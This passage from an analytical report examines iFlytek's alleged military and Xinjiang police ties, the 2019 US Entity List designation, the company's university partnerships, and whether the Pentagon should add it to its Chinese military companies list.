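The opposing view is that this is ordinary procurement. Armed forces tend to buy translation software from the companies that make it, whether or not they have a broader strategy. The Pentagon has itself spent years trying to buy more from commercial companies, and McFaul and colleagues took the term "nontraditional vendor" from a report by a US defence advisory board. The companies also have commercial reasons to bid, since military contracts can carry higher margins than civilian sales and registered suppliers can get subsidies and a better reputation. The many new companies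 may reflect the very fast growth of China's whole technology sector in those years.

The disagreement is about what would have happened without the policy, which two years of award notices can't show. A comparison with contracts from before the reforms would help, as would a record of iFlytek Digital getting a subsidy or military licence because of them. McFaul and colleagues write that efforts to widen procurement "may be yielding results", but that it is unclear whether military-civil fusion is responsible. That caution seems right. The PLA is getting the kind of supplier that the policy is supposed to provide, which is some evidence that the policy works, but iFlytek Digital could well have won the contracts without it.

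The contracts also don't show that the state directed anyone to do the work. A company that wins a tender has usually chosen to bid. According to a paper from Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, quoted by Defense One, Chinese policy "shapes the wider environment" for AI companies and does not impose direct control through ownership or funding. If that is right, iFlytek Digital could serve the state's military aims simply by looking for customers.

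### What iFlytek says about military business

iFlytek does not list defence among its main lines of business in its 2025 annual report. This fits with its having sold iFlytek Digital. It does not rule out small military sales, which, like police ones, could sit under other headings.

iFlytek's other remarks are ambiguous. The 2019 comment to Reuters about "security matters" concerned security agencies, so it was not an admission of sales to the armed forces. The 2017 advertisement for "national defense" customers is more direct, but iFlytek still owned iFlytek Digital then and may have been advertising that business, which it has since sold.

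## How did the allegations shape US policy?

The main US action against iFlytek came in October 2019, when the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The decision concerned the police allegations, not the military ones. The Pentagon did not include iFlytek or iFlytek Digital in its June 2026 list of Chinese military companies. The reports that influenced these decisions are harder to identify, though the dates rule some out.

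### The 2019 decision

The listing took effect on 9 October 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), covers 28 organisations. Twenty belong to the police in Xinjiang: the regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus and a police college. The other eight are companies: iFlytek, the camera makers Dahua and Hikvision, the facial-recognition companies Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu, the digital-forensics company Meiya Pico, and Yixin Science and Technology.

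The Bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, found that the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the companies were "enabling" such activities. It called all 28 "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign of detention and surveillance in Xinjiang. It cited only foreign policy grounds, not national security, and did not mention the PLA or military-civil fusion.

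A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has taken part in such activities or poses a significant risk of doing so. That is far below the standard for a criminal conviction. The listing shows that US officials believed the allegations about iFlytek, but the committee did not publish its facts, so outsiders have no new evidence to check.

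The only company-specific details in the notice are the addresses. The Bureau gave Xinjiang addresses for Dahua, Hikvision, Meiya Pico and Yixin, but only the Hefei head office for iFlytek, although iFlytek had a subsidiary called Xinjiang iFlytek. The notice also listed the Kashgar prefecture police, possibly the same police bureau that had named an iFlytek subsidiary as its sole supplier of voiceprint systems. This fits the public evidence but doesn't show that the committee used that evidence.

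Exporters need a licence whether iFlytek is the buyer, a middleman or the final user. The rule covers American goods and some foreign products made with American technology. The Bureau presumes it will refuse applications, except those for some protective, detection and medical products, which it considers case by case. The usual licensing exceptions don't apply, although goods already on their way on 9 October could still be delivered.

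An Entity List entry does not freeze a company's assets, stop Americans from buying its products or bar universities from accepting its money. Press accounts often describe iFlytek's listing as a ban on doing business with the company, which is too broad.

### Who asked for the listing?

Members of Congress had been asking for such restrictions for over a year. Much of the pressure came from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights in China. In May 2018 its chairs, Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Chris Smith, wrote to Commerce Secretary Ross to ask whether export controls covered technology used for domestic repression, and whether officials were discussing restrictions on Xinjiang's police (*Chairs Ask Commerce Secretary Ross About Sale of Surveillance Technology*).

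In September 2018, the chairs of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China went further and asked the Commerce Department to add Xinjiang's security agencies, and any businesses profiting from the surge in security spending there, to the Entity List (*Chairs Urge Commerce Secretary to Expand U.S. "Entity List"*, 2018). Thirteen months later, the department listed 20 police bodies and eight companies. This is the best evidence of outside influence on the decision, because the request and the listing both covered security agencies and companies.

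It does not explain how iFlytek came to be one of the eight. In April 2019 more than 40 lawmakers wrote to President Trump's top advisers to urge tighter export controls over Xinjiang, but the companies they singled out were Hikvision and Dahua, according to Taipei Times (2019). Three other publications from before the decision did name iFlytek:

- Human Rights Watch published its findings on iFlytek and police voice collection in October 2017. Its China director, Sophie Richardson, repeated the allegation about phone surveillance in a Washington Post article in August 2019.
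- Reuters published its investigation of iFlytek's police contracts in June 2019.
- The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (2019) put iFlytek among nine companies that had "reportedly sold technology to Chinese authorities" for surveillance. The print file of this annual report carries a stamp of 4 October 2019, three days before Commerce signed its notice.

The word "reportedly" suggests that the Commission was relying on published accounts, so the earlier investigations probably reached Congress. But Commerce does not seem to have worked from the Commission's nine names, since only five of them were among the eight companies Commerce named.

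iFlytek's name had also been circulating in connection with export controls for some time. Dai and Meng, in *Chinese AI firms hunker down as reports indicate they are next*, described the industry bracing for restrictions before they came. In early September, Sherriff-Scott (2019), in *Queen's University signs research deals with two controversial Chinese tech giants*, wrote that iFlytek was one of a handful of companies that the US had considered blacklisting.

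ASPI's report on iFlytek cannot have prompted the decision, because it appeared afterward, in November 2019. Human Rights Watch and Reuters had published the main documents by then and could plausibly have influenced it. But the committee includes departments with access to classified intelligence and may have had its own information. The notice cites no outside report, so the influence of any single one is unproven.

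### How iFlytek and Beijing responded

iFlytek said it would appeal to the US authorities. It expected no significant effect on its daily operations and put its US revenue at 0.01% of the total in 2018, as Lai and Lv (2019), in *Hikvision, iFlytek and Other Sanctioned Chinese Firms Protest US Trade Ban*, reported. Liu Qingfeng repeated the plan to appeal in a memo to staff, according to TechNode (2019). He also told them that the company had prepared a contingency plan and that "no power can stop us", in a letter summarised in CSET's *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives*.

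Hikvision called the decision "groundless", and Megvii said it lacked "any factual basis". iFlytek's reported statements dealt mostly with its business. Its closest response to the accusation came in November, when Liu said that the company had strong internal controls and would not infringe on privacy or human rights (Goh, Sun and Ruwitch, 2019, *After U.S. blacklisting, iFlytek chief says firm will stick to law*). This general assurance does not address the contracts with police in Xinjiang.

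Geng Shuang, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said on 8 October that "there are no human rights issues in Xinjiang" and that the US was inventing an excuse to interfere in China's internal affairs. He defended the policies there as legitimate counterterrorism, which implied that the companies had done nothing wrong by supplying the police.

The outcome of iFlytek's appeal is unclear, but SpyLedger, a website that tracks surveillance companies, shows the listing as active. Removing a company takes a unanimous committee vote, while adding one takes only a majority, so a single department can keep iFlytek on the list.

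The company won one concession. In February 2020 it told the Shenzhen stock exchange that Commerce would let it buy American medical supplies for use against Covid-19, according to *U.S. Allows China's iFlyTek to Resume Purchases of American-Made Medical Products* (Ding, 2020). This softened the restrictions only slightly, because the original notice had already set medical products aside for case-by-case review.

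### What the listing cost iFlytek

The listing's early effects look small. South China Morning Post's *China's AI champion iFlyTek says 2019 revenue will exceed US$1.4 billion* reports that the company forecast a rise in 2019 net profit of 35% to 65%. Liu said that iFlytek had stocked up on US chips, already trained its AI on domestic servers and was working with Chinese suppliers on replacements, according to China Services Info's *iFlytek banking on third-party developers for platform growth*. A year later, he still said that the listing had had little impact, according to Global Times' *iFlyTek largely unaffected by US blacklisting*. As chairman, Liu has obvious reasons to reassure investors, but the profit forecast supports his claim for the first few months.

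Computing power was the bigger problem in the long run. By September 2025, sanctions had forced iFlytek to give up chips from Nvidia, the leading American maker, and commit to Chinese ones from Huawei and others, according to Caixin Global's *iFlytek to Funnel 330 Million From Fundraiser Into Leasing Domestic AI Muscle* (2025). The Entity List was only part of the cause. From October 2022 the US also restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to all of China, so iFlytek would have had trouble buying them even without being listed.

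Chinese commentators had predicted something like this. Tie Liu, whom CSET quotes, wrote in October 2019 that losing Nvidia's chips would be "very painful" but would eventually help China's own chip industry. If that is right, the listing raised iFlytek's costs and gave its Chinese suppliers a large customer. The official reason for the listing was what iFlytek sells to the police, and neither effect shows that the listing changed that.

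### The university partnerships

The allegations also affected iFlytek's ties with North American universities, several of which had taken its money. Most of what is known about these ties comes from the same June 2019 Reuters investigation that covered the police contracts.

| University | Arrangement | Purpose | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| York (Toronto) | $1.5 million, announced 2015 | Machine-learning laboratory and a professorship | Said it was unaware of the Xinjiang business |
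| Rutgers Business School | $1 million, announced 2017 | Five-year data-mining project | Ended by mutual agreement in February 2019, with no reason given |
| MIT | Five-year agreement, 2018 | Health care, speech recognition and "more human-like AI" | Ended in February 2020 |
| Princeton | Gift to one faculty member's work | Basic research | Denied that it had a "strategic cooperation" agreement, as iFlytek had claimed |
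| Queen's (Ontario) | About 727,000 Canadian dollars over three years | Deep learning for speech | Defended the deal after the listing |

MIT's agreement was the most prominent. MIT News' *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek* shows that Liu signed it with Daniela Rus, the director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. When Reuters asked about the agreement a year later, the laboratory said it had considered the concerns and decided to continue because the results of all three projects could be published openly and the work was unlikely to have immediate applications. Randall Davis, who led the health project, said iFlytek had sent nobody to work in his laboratory and had no exclusive access to his results.

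Reuters found no evidence that any of the universities it covered had directly helped to create technology for iFlytek, or that their work was intended for Xinjiang. The research could still have been useful to iFlytek, since MIT and Queen's were both working on speech, the company's speciality, and anyone can use published results. But because the results were published, ending a partnership would not have kept them from iFlytek.

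The listing prompted MIT to say that week that it would review its relationships with all the newly listed organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Project Is Under Review at MIT After U.S. Blacklists Company* (2019). Michael Kratsios, the White House technology chief, travelled to Boston in November to warn against working with such companies.

The Washington Times (2020) reported that MIT ended the agreement in February 2020, after a review under tighter guidelines for Chinese funding. Maria Zuber, MIT's vice-president for research, said that the university took concerns about national security, economic security and human rights "very seriously", but did not say which of these concerns had led to the decision. Kratsios publicly thanked MIT and urged other institutions to follow. The listing and some persuasion were probably enough to end the partnership without a government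 ban.

The allegations did not lead every university to cut ties with iFlytek. A Queen's spokesman said that the university took direction from the Canadian government on national security and had received no directives about Chinese companies, according to The Queen's Journal's *US blacklists Chinese tech company funding research at Queen's*. The article also says that several American universities had cut ties with iFlytek over its police work before the listing. The Reuters findings don't support this. Of the four universities Reuters covered, only Rutgers had ended its arrangement by then, and it gave no reason.

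### The Pentagon's list

The Section 1260H list is named after part of a US defence law for the 2021 fiscal year, which requires the Pentagon to publish it every year until the end of 2030. To qualify as a "Chinese military company", a company must meet three tests:

1. It has a tie to the Chinese military or state. Either the PLA or one of several other state bodies owns it, controls it or has an affiliation with it, directly or indirectly, or it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry.
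2. It provides commercial services, manufactures, produces or exports.
3. It operates in the United States, directly or indirectly.

Legally, the Pentagon's list mainly restricts the department's own purchasing. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 the ban extends, with some exceptions, to buying their products through other suppliers. The list does not restrict exports to those companies. The Entity List, which already includes iFlytek, restricts exports but would not stop the Pentagon from buying iFlytek's products.

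Either of the two ties is enough to meet the first test. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) lists the internet company Tencent only for an indirect affiliation with the PLA, and the solar manufacturer JA Solar only as a fusion contributor. The Pentagon counted JA Solar as a contributor because it holds the titles "Little Giant" and "Single Champion", which Chinese authorities give to promising specialist companies.

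Five of the eight companies that Commerce listed in 2019 are also on the Pentagon's June 2026 list. In the table, SASAC is the commission that holds the central government's stakes in state companies.

| Company on the 2019 Entity List notice | Pentagon's grounds in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hikvision | Indirect SASAC ownership, affiliation with the PLA, fusion contributor |
| Dahua | Indirect SASAC ownership, affiliation with the industry ministry |
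| SenseTime | Indirect affiliation with SASAC, fusion contributor |
| Yitu | Indirect SASAC ownership, indirect affiliation with the PLA and other bodies |
| Meiya Pico (now SDIC Intelligence) | Indirect SASAC ownership and control, indirect affiliation with security forces and police |
| iFlytek | Not listed |
| Megvii | Not listed |
| Yixin | Not listed |

The facial-recognition company CloudWalk and the drone maker DJI are also on the Pentagon's list. ASPI covered both in the same 2019 update as iFlytek, along with Dahua, SenseTime, Yitu and Meiya Pico. An ASPI report therefore doesn't predict a Pentagon listing very well.

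The number of PLA contracts a company has won doesn't explain whether it is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The drone maker Chengdu JOUAV is listed, although it won fewer contracts in CSET's data than iFlytek Digital, which is not. The Pentagon gives its grounds for listing companies in a few formulaic sentences and cites no contracts, so it is unclear how much weight contracts carry. It also doesn't explain why it leaves companies out, and the law requires it to publish only the unclassified part of the list.

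In December 2025, nine committee and subcommittee chairmen in Congress asked the Pentagon to add companies in seven sectors to its list (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025). They named only DeepSeek under large AI models and did not mention iFlytek anywhere.

The letter came three months after CSET's study of PLA suppliers. It cites older CSET research and ASPI's database of Chinese universities, but only about organisations other than iFlytek. Its case against DeepSeek also rests partly on a US official's statement that the company appears in more than 150 procurement records. So this kind of research reaches Congress, but in this letter it did not lead to a request about iFlytek.

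### Should the Pentagon list iFlytek?

The case for listing iFlytek depends mainly on how broad the tests for listing are. China Mobile, its largest shareholder, is on the list because SASAC owns and controls it. The Pentagon seems to count minority holdings as indirect ownership, since it describes Unitree, a robot maker controlled by its founder, as indirectly owned. On that reading, China Mobile's stake of just under 10% might be enough to list iFlytek.

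iFlytek may also qualify as a fusion contributor. The Washington Times quotes a 2018 White House report that placed the company in a Hefei industrial zone, one of at least 28 national military-civil fusion bases. The Pentagon used location in such a zone as a ground against DJI, the carmaker BYD and others. China's science ministry also named iFlytek a national champion in voice AI in 2017, which resembles the titles that the Pentagon held against JA Solar.

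iFlytek also has a more direct, though slight, connection to the military. A photograph published with Dai and Meng's article shows an iFlytek robot at the PLA General Hospital in Beijing. Although a hospital robot is not a weapon, Moolenaar and colleagues cited the phone maker Xiaomi's joint medical research with the same hospital as a reason to list Xiaomi.

One objection is that none of this shows that iFlytek sells military technology. The well-documented military contracts belong to iFlytek Digital. If the Pentagon listed iFlytek on these grounds, many people would mistake the decision for a finding about military sales.

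The Pentagon could also have trouble showing that iFlytek meets the requirement of operating in the United States. The company's US revenue was tiny in 2018, and it still sells little outside China. The requirement covers operating "directly or indirectly", which gives the Pentagon some leeway, but it would still have to identify an American business. The same requirement applies to iFlytek Digital, which has no known US business, although the evidence of its military ties is much stronger.

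In 2021 a federal court threw out the Pentagon's designation of Xiaomi under an earlier law because the evidence did not adequately show that the PLA owned, controlled or was affiliated with the company. DJI lost a similar challenge in September 2025, when the court relied on the company's contribution to China's defence industry. The DJI ruling suggests that the fusion test would be the safer legal basis for a case against iFlytek.

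The Pentagon could probably make a plausible legal case for listing iFlytek if it can show that the company does business in the United States. The resulting ban would have only a modest practical benefit, since it would matter only if the Pentagon or its suppliers wanted iFlytek's products. The listing might have more effect by discouraging investors and research partners, as the Entity List seems to have done at MIT.
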